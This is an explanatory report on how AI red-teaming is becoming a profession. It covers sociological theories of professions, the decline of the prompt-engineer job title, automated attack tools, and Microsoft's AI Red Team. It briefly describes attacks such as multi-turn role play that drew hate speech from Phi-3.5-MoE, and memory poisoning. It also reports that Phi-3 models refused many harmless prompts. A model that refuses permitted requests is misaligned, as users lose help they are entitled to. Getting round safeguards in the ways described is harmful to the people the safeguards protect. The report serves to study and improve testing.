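# How AI red-teaming is becoming a profession and who controls its standards

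## Red-teaming and what turns an occupation into a profession

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking or misusing an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour before someone else does. A tester may try to make a chatbot leak private data, give dangerous advice or take an action its operator has forbidden. Until about 2022, few people did this for a living. Since then, employers have created job titles and in-house teams for it, training bodies have begun to offer exams, specialist firms have opened, and several groups have drafted standards. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), began admitting outside evaluators to their offices.

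Doctors, lawyers and accountants took similar steps as their occupations became professions. Sociologists have studied the effects of such steps since the 1930s and disagree about them. A profession may give its members enough standing to report what a client would rather not hear, but it may also keep out people who would have noticed problems that its members never learned to look for. The disagreement has practical importance in AI because governments and buyers often have little besides testers' reports to help them decide whether to trust a model.

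### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game, *Kriegsspiel*, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to those colours. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was using the name formally by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

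After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army broadened the term. Its University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, began teaching officers and officials to question assumptions and argue against a plan while there was still time to change it. This kind of red team challenges ideas and need not involve computers. Majumdar and colleagues regard this critical thinking as the original purpose of red-teaming and complain that AI companies, which mostly test things they have already built, have lost sight of it.

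Computer security adopted the adversarial side of red-teaming. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, set up red teams that acted as attackers against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar groups, called "tiger teams". Security specialists distinguish this work from penetration testing, in which a hired expert looks for weaknesses in a given system. A red team starts from an adversary, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and works out what that adversary would do, which may include sending a deceptive email or visiting the building under a false name.

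Developers of language models widened the meaning of "red-teaming" again when they adopted the term. A language model can insult a user, discriminate against a job applicant or encourage someone in distress to hurt themselves, all without anyone breaking into a system. Security teams look mainly for economic and reputational damage to organisations, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), whereas these harms fall on users and the people around them. AI companies still used the same term for both kinds of search. Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Some had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but more had a loose one, such as finding anything "harmful".

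President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI officially adopted the broad meaning of red-teaming. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. Dedicated teams would mostly do the work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system and risks from its misuse. The order mentioned red-teaming eight times and directed the Department of Commerce and other agencies to write guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues point out that it did not specify which harms a test had to cover, who besides the developer should take part, or what should happen to the results.

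President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its wording is still in use to some extent. Majumdar and colleagues give a working definition that is almost the same, including the controlled environment and the developer's collaboration. That collaboration matters for any question of control because, under this definition, the company being tested normally takes part in the testing.

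### Terms for tests and for testers

People in the field use the vocabulary loosely, and several disputes about independence turn out to be partly disputes about words.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour | A tester poses as a patient and tries to get a medical chatbot to recommend an unsafe dose |
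| Evaluation | Any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do; red-teaming is one kind | A researcher gives a model 500 chemistry questions and counts the right answers |
| Audit | An examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported judgement | An auditor checks a hiring tool against a city's rules on bias and reports whether it complies |
| Assurance | Measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is; it includes audits and red-teaming | A hospital asks for an audit, a red-team report and an impact assessment before it buys a diagnostic tool |
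| First-party testing | Testing by the developer itself | The developer's own staff attack a model before its release |
| Second-party testing | Testing by a body under contract to the developer | The developer hires a security firm for three weeks |
| Third-party testing | Testing by a body with no such contract | University researchers open an ordinary account and publish what they find |
| Certification | Recognition that a person has shown a stated competence, usually by examination | A tester passes an exam and lists it on a CV |
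| Accreditation | Recognition that an organisation is competent to test or certify | A national body inspects a laboratory and adds it to a register |
| Licensing | A legal rule that only approved people or firms may do certain work | A state forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine |

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) draw much the same distinctions in *Going pro?*, a study of the AI assurance industry, and follow the British government in using "assurance" as the umbrella term. They add that the boundary between second- and third-party work is often unclear in practice, and that people sometimes call both an "independent audit". A firm that the developer pays is a second party however it describes itself. This payment is a conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, employment or relationship that could bias a tester's judgement, whether or not it does.

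Independent red-teamers usually get less access, though. Outsiders without a contract usually see only what any customer sees, while experts who work with a developer sometimes get a version of the model without its safety guardrails, as Feffer and colleagues found. Embedded evaluators get even more access. They are outside organizations whose staff work inside a developer, with access to internal systems and employees. Their staff may learn far more than a university researcher with an ordinary account, but they also have more to lose if the developer withdraws that access.

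The difference between red-teaming and an audit also affects what people are willing to reveal. An auditor checks a company against criteria fixed beforehand, so the company can pass. A red team looks for failures that may not be on any list, and if it finds none, it has shown only that it did not succeed with the time and access it had. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2000 warning by the security researchers Wood and Duggan that people who mistake red-teaming for an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. An organisation that expects to be judged has a reason to hide its weak points from the red team.

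### The road to professional status

Professionalization is the process by which an occupation acquires training, entry rules, associations, codes of conduct and control over its own work. The American sociologist Harold Wilensky gave the best-known account of it. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, list its seven stages:

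1. People begin to do the work full time.
2. Someone opens a training school.
3. A university offers a course.
4. Practitioners form a regional association.
5. They form a national association.
6. The state recognises them through a licensing law.
7. They adopt a formal code of ethics.

Not every occupation followed this order, and Wilensky attributed the deviations to the power struggles that all occupations go through. He also thought that the outward signs mattered less than what they were meant to support. Trappenburg and Noordegraaf explain in *Fighting the Enemy Within?* that, for Wilensky, professionals have specialised knowledge and a service ideal, which together can earn them autonomy. The public lets doctors judge one another's work because it believes that only doctors know enough to do so and that they put patients before income. The case for self-government fails if either belief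 does.

Wilensky did not expect many occupations to get that far. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a one-page commentary on his own article, he wrote that its most original idea concerned the kind of knowledge that can support a profession (Wilensky, 1980). If the knowledge is too general, laypeople feel they already have it, and if it is too narrow and specific, it is "easily programmed", meaning that somebody can turn it into a routine. A secure profession rests on knowledge in between, part of which people learn from books and part of which they can learn only by practising under supervision.

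Both vagueness and automation make it harder for AI red-teaming to become a profession. Feffer and colleagues find the official descriptions so vague that they ask whether red-teaming is the stuff of policy or "the stuff of vibes". Majumdar and colleagues think a large proportion of the work could run through structured, automated frameworks, and some developers already use language models to attack other language models. Wilensky's phrase "easily programmed" is then literally true of part of the job. A profession would still need people to judge where to look, but that judgement is also the hardest part for an examiner to mark.

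Sociologists had lost confidence in lists of stages and traits by the late 1960s. One review in 1969 counted twenty models of what a profession is, many of them idealised versions of nineteenth-century law and medicine. Everett Hughes, an influential sociologist who studied occupations, had by then stopped asking whether an occupation was a profession and instead asked under what circumstances its members tried to make it one, which raises the question of their motives.

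### Closing a market, claiming a problem

In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson compared England and the United States and argued that members of an occupation seek to professionalize for income and status. She described professionalization as a collective project in which a group turns scarce expertise into a sheltered market. The group agrees on a body of knowledge, persuades schools to teach it and tries to make the resulting credential a condition of entry. If it succeeds, its members face fewer competitors and can charge more. Limiting who may sell a service in this way is called market closure.

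Closure can protect the quality of work as well as practitioners' income. The older, functionalist school of sociology defended entry barriers because they keep unqualified people out. The same exam may do both, so finding out whether it protects quality requires knowing whether the people it rejected did worse work than the people it admitted.

Critics have also questioned how far Larson's account applies. *Accountants and the professional project*, a reply from the history of accounting, argues that accountants wanted exclusive use of their titles, "CA" in Britain and "CPA" in the United States, to set themselves apart from other sellers, and never needed a monopoly of the work. Economists make a similar distinction between certification and licensing, which FindLaw sets out. Buyers can use certification as information and still hire an uncertified person, whereas licensing removes that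 choice, and critics note that sellers' earnings rise as competition declines. On this view, a voluntary certificate for AI testers is fairly harmless. It becomes less so if the large buyers all require it, because that would affect uncertified testers much as a licensing law would.

Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), shifted attention from the group to the work. A later review, also called *The system of professions*, sums up his model as a competition between professions for jurisdiction over solvable problems. Jurisdiction means an occupation's recognised claim to a kind of problem, as when most people take a broken leg to a doctor. On this account, no profession's history makes sense by itself, because each takes over problems that another loses or neglects. Abstract knowledge decides these contests, because it allows an occupation to redefine a problem in its own terms,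 fend off rivals and claim new problems. Licences and ethics codes do not decide them. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's observation that beauticians have licences and estate agents have ethics codes.

AI red-teaming is now the subject of such a contest. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They draw on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams, which shows two communities that barely overlap. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. The AI papers all did, but none reported the preparatory stages that are routine in security work, such as scanning a system and analysing its vulnerabilities. Since attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it, Sinha and colleagues want one combined practice that uses the rules of engagement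 and disclosure procedures already established in security. They also report the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security practices would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change.

Sinha and colleagues' argument is strong where there is an attacker but weaker for harms that don't need one, such as a chatbot that slowly makes a lonely user worse. They say a security team should consult psychologists or sociologists if the goals of the engagement include such harms. But by then others have set the goals and framed the problem, and the psychologist only advises on it. Majumdar and colleagues would put ethicists, policy experts and specialists in the field of use on the team itself. This is a disagreement about jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, and its outcome affects which failures testers look for.

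### Professions against markets and managers

Larson and Abbott both describe groups that pursue their own advantage. Eliot Freidson, another American sociologist, came to defend professions against the alternatives, markets and bureaucracy. In a 2001 book he argued, in Trappenburg and Noordegraaf's summary, that professional work follows a different logic from either. In a market, customers decide what good work is by paying for it or going elsewhere. Managers decide in a bureaucracy, and practitioners decide in a profession. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, who draw on Freidson, define professionalism as members' control over "the definition, performance and evaluation of their work".

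AI testers mostly answer to customers or managers. A tester employed by a developer has a manager who may want to release the model on time, and a testing firm has a client whose next contract it wants to win. In both cases, whoever judges the tester also has an interest in a clean result. Wilensky concluded in 1964 that an orientation towards clients undermines control by colleagues. If Freidson is right, it would help testers if other testers' opinions of them also affected their careers.

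How much it would help is less certain. *Markets vs. professions*, an essay in Freidson's spirit, takes the financial boom and bust of the 1990s as proof that markets depend on the integrity of professionals. But demanding exams and codes of ethics were evidently not enough to make the professionals who advised Enron and Parmalat stand up to their clients. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick write that accounting frauds like those at the two companies could not have happened without the advisers' acquiescence, if not complicity.

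Large employers can also reshape a profession. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Introduction: Professions and organizations*, describe how the biggest British law firms replaced the broad training programme that the Law Society favoured for young lawyers with their own, which focused narrowly on corporate work. AI red-teaming has even less protection from such influence than law, because it is a new occupation and its best-known employers are a handful of AI companies. In-house AI red teams look more like personnel managers or marketers than barristers. Muzio and Kirkpatrick note that occupations such as personnel management and marketing could never control who entered their labour market, and gained influence by occupying important positions inside companies.

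Wilensky also found that bureaucracy weakens the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy. A salaried red-teamer may therefore have complete freedom over how to attack a model but still come to see the work as serving only the employer.

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike, whether or not the methods they come to share are any good. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from others on whom an organisation depends. Under mimetic pressure, managers who are unsure what works copy someone who appears successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

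*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) later combined the empirical studies of this theory and found strong support for imitation and mixed support for the other two. If AI testing follows the same pattern, a method may spread mainly because one prominent developer uses it. Later exams and regulations would then make official a method that nobody had compared with the alternatives.

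### Two predictions

These theories support two rival forecasts for AI red-teaming. The hopeful one builds on Wilensky's service ideal and on Freidson. In this forecast, shared training makes testers more skilled and gives them a common idea of what an adequate test is. If a client asks a tester to drop a finding, the tester can then reply that no competent colleague would do so. This reply is more credible if an association expels people for bad work, because the tester would risk their career by giving in. Testers would resist clients more often, and buyers would have better reason to trust the reports.

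The pessimistic forecast draws more on Larson and on DiMaggio and Powell. An examiner needs questions with clear answers, and it is easier to mark whether a candidate got a model to reveal a hidden password than whether the candidate noticed that the model gives worse advice to people who write in dialect. Candidates study what the exam covers, employers hire those who passed, and the measurable attacks gradually come to define red-teaming. Social workers, linguists or teenagers who use the product every day lack the credential, so the harms they would have noticed drop out of the test's scope, meaning the list of systems, behaviours and harms it is allowed or required to cover.

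Some of this happens even without exams. Feffer and colleagues report that testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful output was easy to produce there, and that more complex risks may have gone untested. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employees who did red-teaming had little proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, and they add that most testing processes cover only English. Exams could correct such gaps if they covered these subjects. Groves and colleagues interviewed fifteen professionals and experts in assurance, testing, standards and training, who were divided on written standards. Some wanted them for consistency and clarity, while others said that in practice standards often limit both the work and its results.

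Computer security faced the same choice earlier. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) advised the US government on whether to turn that field into a profession, and mostly recommended waiting. It accepted that professional status can provide quality control, but warned that it can also create barriers to new entrants and that credentials can create false certainty about who is best for a job. A standard may also be out of date by the time people agree on it, or stop them from learning anything further. The report recommended professionalizing an occupation only when its characteristics are well defined and stable, its workforce has observed deficiencies, and the benefits outweigh the costs.

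AI red-teaming probably meets the condition about deficiencies, given the gaps just described, but it does not yet meet the one about stability. Feffer and colleagues found no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria of success, and the systems being tested change faster than those that worried the committee in 2013. The hopeful forecast could still be right, but this instability makes the timing of exams and standards more important than their advocates tend to admit.

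The two forecasts differ in observable ways. If the hopeful one is right, we should see testers refusing scopes that are too narrow, reports that embarrass paying clients, and people losing credentials for poor work. If the pessimistic one is right, we should see exams concentrating on attacks that are easy to mark, and professional AI testers coming from fewer and fewer backgrounds. Both could also be partly right if testers become more skilled and more honest about a shrinking range of problems.

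Four questions help to tell which way a given team, exam, firm or law is pushing:

- **Who defines the work?** Whoever writes down what counts as a test has a large say in which harms people look for. Abbott's contests over jurisdiction are about this power.
- **Who admits the workers?** An employer, an exam board, an accreditation body or a legislature may hold the gate, and Larson's question is whether they use it to keep out bad testers or merely other testers.
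- **Who pays?** A developer that buys a test of its own model can decline to buy the next one. Government money or a charitable grant removes that particular conflict of interest and may bring others.
- **Who can discipline?** A medical board can take away a doctor's licence. Where testers have no comparable body, the only sanctions are an employer's power to dismiss them and a client's power to hire someone else.

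## The prompt engineer as a job title and what became of it

Prompt engineering grew out of language models as an occupation before red-teaming did. Prompt engineers design the instructions given to a model, including wording, examples and answer format. Red-teamers also write prompts, but to make the model fail. In 2023 prompt engineers quickly acquired a job title, very high advertised salaries and training courses, which correspond to the early steps in Wilensky's sequence. By 2025 most employers had lost interest in the title. Red-teaming draws on much the same skill, so employers could lose interest in it as a job title too.

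### The boom of 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, *Want to land one of A.I.'s lucrative six-figure roles?* (Pringle, 2023) reported advertisements ranging from $200 an hour for remote contract work to $335,000 a year for a full-time post. According to TIME for Kids' *This AI Job Is Hot*, Anthropic was offering up to $335,000 for a "prompt engineer and librarian" in San Francisco and wanted someone with "a creative hacker spirit". The advertisement asked for basic programming skills but encouraged people to apply even if they lacked some of the qualifications. Boston Children's Hospital also advertised a post. In May the World Economic Forum called prompt engineering the number one new job of 2023, according to CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (2023), an already sceptical article published that August. A McKinsey survey that year, cited by Salesforce Ben,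 found that 7% of organisations adopting AI had hired prompt engineers.

The money attracted teachers. Rob Lennon began selling online courses in December 2022 and soon had around 2,000 students. *Forget Prompt Engineering* (Crouse, 2025) reports that other courses promised a quick route to a high-paying job. Employers had little reason to ask for certificates, though. Stephen Hellier, a London recruiter whom Pringle interviewed, expected employers to set candidates a practical task, because the job depended on the ability to build prompts and not on experience. He forecast that demand would peak in about two years.

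On the job site Indeed, searches for prompt engineer roles rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell back to between 20 and 30, according to figures that People Matters takes from the *Wall Street Journal*. These figures measure jobseekers' interest in the role, not the number of jobs available.

### Counting the jobs

The most careful count comes from Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), two researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland. For *Prompt Engineer*, they collected LinkedIn advertisements from 60 countries on 7 April 2025, searching by exact job title for prompt engineers and for four established jobs that might have absorbed the work: data engineer, data analyst, data scientist and machine learning engineer. After removing duplicates, they had 20,662 advertisements, of which 72, or about 0.3%, were for prompt engineers. (Their separate counts for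 the five jobs add up to about 22,600, but the share is still about 0.3%.) Machine learning engineer, the least advertised of the other four, had 1,958.

Vu and Oppenlaender then used a language model to extract the skills in each advertisement and grouped similar ones. Communication and teamwork each made up 21.9% of the personal skills that employers wanted from prompt engineers, and problem-solving 15.8%. Among technical skills, AI and machine learning came first with 22.8%, followed by a group labelled "Agile & Testing" with 18.7%. This second group is doubtful evidence for their claim that prompt engineers do a great deal of testing, because 47 of the mentions in it are the phrase "prompt engineering" and only three are of A/B testing, which means comparing two versions of something. Their main conclusion, that prompt engineering is a skill for many professions and not a profession of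 its own, is sounder. They base it on how few employers wanted a person who did nothing else, even though the mix of skills differed from that of all four established jobs.

A one-day sample cannot show a trend, and 72 advertisements is a small number. Vu and Oppenlaender also left out "AI engineer", a title that likely covers some of the same work, because employers use it for several different jobs. They argue that April 2025 was a good time for prompt engineers, since people still wrote most prompts by hand. Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, came into wide use only late that year. But the search figures suggest that enthusiasm had peaked two years earlier, so the sample may have been taken well into the title's decline.

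In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, prompt engineer ranked second from bottom among the new roles companies were considering, according to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* puts AI security specialist near the top, at 31%. In Fore's *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (2025), Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava said that prompt engineering was still a good skill to have but "not an entire title".

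The title is fairly clearly becoming rarer, but the 2026 evidence includes no count directly comparable with those 72 advertisements, so the size of any further decline is uncertain. *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* (Hatton and Lowney) describes titles such as "prompt engineer" as the exception. In its data from Lightcast, a firm that tracks job advertisements, AI occupations of every kind made up 0.3% of postings in the first quarter of 2026. Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Fields (2026) that people with the pure title are "a rarer thing" in his experience, and that many others do the work as data analysts or AI agent engineers. In *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?*, Januschewsky (2026) reviewed the studies and job data in October and concluded that the title is becoming less common but the skill survives.

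The job title "prompt engineer" is still in use. Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026) reports, with some surprise, that it still appears in a survey of AI jobs by the French recruiter Silkhom. Korn Ferry says that companies that build language models still employ prompt engineers.

### Why the title faded

The usual explanation is that the models improved. Early chatbots often misunderstood requests, but later ones follow loose wording and ask when something is unclear. In 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that nobody would be doing prompt engineering in five years.

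Better models do not fully explain the job title's decline, because employers asked for the skill far more often as the models improved. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 1,400 American job advertisements that mentioned prompt engineering in 2023 and nearly 6,300 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same firm's data, counts 22,227 for 2025. Better models may have removed the need for a specialist but not the need for some competence. Even that need may be starting to shrink at the simplest level. Walla's *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים. עכשיו המעסיקים כבר רוצים משהו אחר* (2026), an Israeli article about a report from the software company Workday, says that demand for basic AI skills fell 25% within months while demand for deeper ones rose. The timing also suggests that hype played a part, because jobseekers' interest peaked in April 2023,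 when the models were still crude.

A better-supported explanation is that the skill spread to other jobs. Vu and Oppenlaender's tables support this, though they say little about it. The phrase "prompt engineering" appears 47 times among the skills in advertisements for prompt engineers and 285 times in those for the four established jobs. Hatton and Lowney attribute 93% of AI adoption in early 2026 to existing occupations that had taken up AI skills. Indeed Hiring Lab counted the American job titles that had at least five advertisements with "AI" in the heading. There were 264 in 2022 and 822 in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly two thirds of the recent titles were outside the technology sector, and one of the advertisements was for a physical therapist. Employers who can train their existing staff seldom need to hire someone just to write prompts, and 47% of the leaders in Microsoft's survey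 listed such training among their main plans.

Prompt engineers also had no way to keep others out of the work, so in Larson's terms the occupation never achieved any market closure. No law reserved the task for them, and employers were inviting applications from people with no background in technology. Open entry cannot explain the decline by itself, because data engineers have no licensing law either and had 8,272 advertisements on the day of the LinkedIn count. Hatton and Lowney point out that "social media" was a skill in marketing jobs before "social media manager" became an occupation, whereas nobody became an "email writer". Neither activity had legal protection. Open entry meant only that employers did not have to keep a specialist once other workers could write adequate prompts.

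### Whose problem a red-teamer solves

Abbott's idea of jurisdiction helps explain why red-teaming might last longer. Prompt engineers claimed jurisdiction over the problem of getting useful answers from a model. But users could usually tell whether an answer was good and try again if it wasn't, and it is hard to defend a claim to a problem that clients can solve themselves. Prompt engineers also lacked the abstract knowledge that Abbott thought decides contests over jurisdiction. Vu and Oppenlaender note a consensus that prompting skills are perishable, and agents have begun to write and refine prompts themselves.

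Red-teamers try to establish whether other people can safely rely on a system. A hospital that buys a chatbot, an insurer that covers the hospital's losses and a regulator that answers to the public all have reason to want to know. They can't find out by briefly using the product, and they have reason to doubt the developer's word. This problem remains as models improve, and these organizations have more to worry about when a model can act on its own.

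One job advertisement shows how prompt engineering and red-teaming overlap. In July 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" at £65,000 to £135,000 a year. The post was in its evaluations team and included drawing out the capabilities of advanced systems, work the government would have wanted done whatever the job was called.

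Recent hiring news about red-teamers is encouraging but should not count for much. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports that the SANS Institute, a security training body, has identified "AI Red Team Specialist" as a new role paying up to $220,000. Cybersecurity job ads requiring AI skills doubled in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*. The training company Learn Prompting now offers a red-teaming exam. This resembles the evidence for prompt engineers in 2023, when their top salaries were higher than those now reported for red-teamers.

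The demand from outsiders is a better reason to expect the work to continue, but it could also weaken if governments reverse their policies, as the US did when President Trump revoked the order that had promoted red-teaming. The need for testing could also outlast the occupation. Security engineers might take on red-teaming, much as Sinha and colleagues recommend, just as other engineers and analysts took on prompt-writing. Testing would then continue under another job title, but perhaps with fewer of the linguists and social scientists who might have entered a separate occupation.

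### Automated attacks

Automation is the closest parallel in red-teaming to what better models did to prompt engineers. In a simple version, one language model writes attacking prompts, the model under test answers them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags answers that look harmful. The cycle can run thousands of times without a person.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for automating red-teaming before arguing against taking it too far. Automation costs less, works faster and lets a company apply the same method to many systems. It also spares people from reading disturbing material all day, which can cause secondary trauma. These are serious advantages, and no human team could try every rewording of an attack by hand.

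Zhang and colleagues object that over-reliance on automation erodes testers' agency, meaning their ability to shape the work and make meaningful decisions in it. If a tool selects the attacks and a classifier labels what counts as harm, testers only check the output and have few occasions to ask whether they are testing for the right thing. Yet the tool needs oversight from somebody who can ask that. Zhang and colleagues suggest having an expert write the original attack and using software to produce variations, or using software to make distressing images easier to look at without hiding what is wrong with them.

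They base much of this on the history of content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from online platforms. Companies automated it partly to save money. The remaining moderators came under pressure to work faster, often without more support, and posts the software wrongly flagged could add to their work. Many left, and some joined class-action lawsuits. The software also missed context, for example by removing pictures of women breastfeeding, and Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

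The comparison is suggestive, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether testers who rely on automated tools find fewer or different failures. In one respect the comparison understates their case, because losing human judgement should matter more in red-teaming than in moderation. Moderators mostly apply existing rules, whereas red-teamers are supposed to find problems for which nobody has written a rule. Zhang and colleagues also assume that scalable tools depend on broad attack strategies fixed in advance, which has become less accurate with agents that can revise their own prompts after each attempt.

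Automation will probably not eliminate red-teaming jobs as completely as better models eliminated prompt engineering jobs. A user who gets good answers from a chatbot no longer needs a prompt engineer, but a regulator who distrusts a developer has much the same reason to distrust a tool that the developer chose, configured and ran. Someone still has to decide which harms to look for, check the classifier's output and take responsibility for the result. This may take fewer people than red-teaming employs now, and they could be harder to train if automation takes over the routine attacks that suit beginners. Help Net Security already reports fewer entry-level openings in cybersecurity.

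Outsiders might accept the tool's score anyway. Without an agreed measure of success, a buyer cannot easily tell whether a hundred thousand automated attempts were better than two weeks' work by a good team, and the larger number may look more thorough. The tool's builder would then largely define the work, and the test would no longer cover harms that the tool's classifier could not recognise.

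## Microsoft's AI Red Team and testing inside the developer

Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote PyRIT, a free public tool that automates attacks in this way. The team's main job is to test Microsoft's own products before they go on sale, which makes it a first-party tester. Microsoft decides what the team tests and hires, pays and can dismiss its members. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the work. All 26 authors worked for Microsoft, so this is the team's account of itself, though they are frank about how much of the work remains guesswork.

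### The team and the experts it borrows

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the team in 2018, according to a column he wrote for SC Media. It first looked for ordinary security holes and inputs that fooled older kinds of machine learning. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant built on a language model, and the team increasingly looked for harmful content too, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Siva Kumar told Susanna Ray, writing for Microsoft's news site, that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin".

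The team's members speak 17 languages, according to Siva Kumar's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025). Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, studied cognitive neuroscience and worked as a national security consultant. In a 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she said that neuroscience led her to the job because attacks on chatbots involve so much manipulation and social engineering.

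The team consults outside experts on the most specialised subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can reliably recognise explicit sexual content but not judge whether an answer about medicine or chemical weapons is dangerous. In several operations the testers could not judge this either, so they asked specialists. The arrangement has since grown, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists ten outside firms with general red-teaming skills, and eight more firms and government institutes with expertise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

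Experts from outside the team can still have some influence over what it looks for. When the team began testing how chatbots respond to people in distress, it worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky replies. The guidelines help define what counts as a failure, so a psychologist who works on them has more say than in the consulting role that Sinha and colleagues had in mind, though Microsoft's staff still decide when responses to distress are worth testing.

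### How a product reaches the team

Most products probably never reach the red team, which takes on what Microsoft describes as novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios. An employee who wants to release a product built on generative AI answers a short set of factual questions about it, and software then assigns the requirements the product must meet. A product also needs a "Sensitive Use" review if someone could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that affects a person's legal status or life opportunities, causes serious physical or psychological injury, or restricts human rights.

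Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. The red team ran just over 100 operations in calendar year 2025. The gap is too large to be explained by the different periods or by the fact that one operation can cover several products. *AI Red Teaming in Practice* (2025), the description of a course the team teaches at the Black Hat security conference, says the team had assessed every high-risk AI system at Microsoft in the past year. That may well be true, but Microsoft decides which systems are high-risk, starting from answers given by people who want to release them. The company says it has added quality checks to this process.

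The team completed about 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering more than 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of these, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. In 2025 alone, the team ran more operations than in that whole period. It has also taken up newer problems, such as attacks that plant false information in a system's memory.

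### One engagement from start to retest

The best-documented engagement concerns Phi-3, a family of language models that Microsoft released in April 2024, the smallest of which could run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the work as a "break-fix" cycle:

1. **Choosing a version.** The training team produced several versions of a model, ran automated tests on them and sent the most promising to the red team.
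2. **Setting the scope.** The red team picked categories of harm from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. They included hate speech, violence, sexual content, bias and help with phishing, and did not have to match the categories that the trainers had prepared for.
3. **Choosing an adversary.** The testers imagined two kinds of people. One was a typical user who simply asks for something harmful, and the other knew some publicly available tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.
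4. **Attacking.** PyRIT sent prompts and scored the replies, and the testers checked the scores and corrected them. They conducted some of the subtler conversations by hand. They also ran the same tests on competing models from Google, Mistral and Meta.
5. **Reporting.** The findings went back to the training team, which wrote new training examples aimed at the weaknesses.
6. **Repairing and retesting.** The trainers retrained the model, measured it again and gave the red team a new version. They repeated the cycle several times.

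Harmful output fell by 75% on average after Microsoft trained the models on examples written in response to the red team's findings, but Microsoft measured the drop with prompts that the red team had used. The figure is therefore good evidence that the training fixed the problems the red team had found, but weaker evidence that the models resist attacks the team had not thought of. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted common tricks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but testers could still get it to produce hate speech and fake news in all four languages through role play over several turns.

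The repairs may also have made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a public test that includes 250 harmless prompts, Phi-3-mini refused 23% of them and Phi-3-medium refused 12%. Meta's Llama 3 refused only 2%, although it refused about as many harmful requests as Phi-3-medium did. A red team that looks only for harmful answers would count a needless refusal as a success, so the trainers needed other tests to detect this.

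*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* calls the red team "centralized and independent". The team was independent of the people who trained the model, which is valuable because they would otherwise have been evaluating their own work, but both groups worked for Microsoft.

### What happens to a finding

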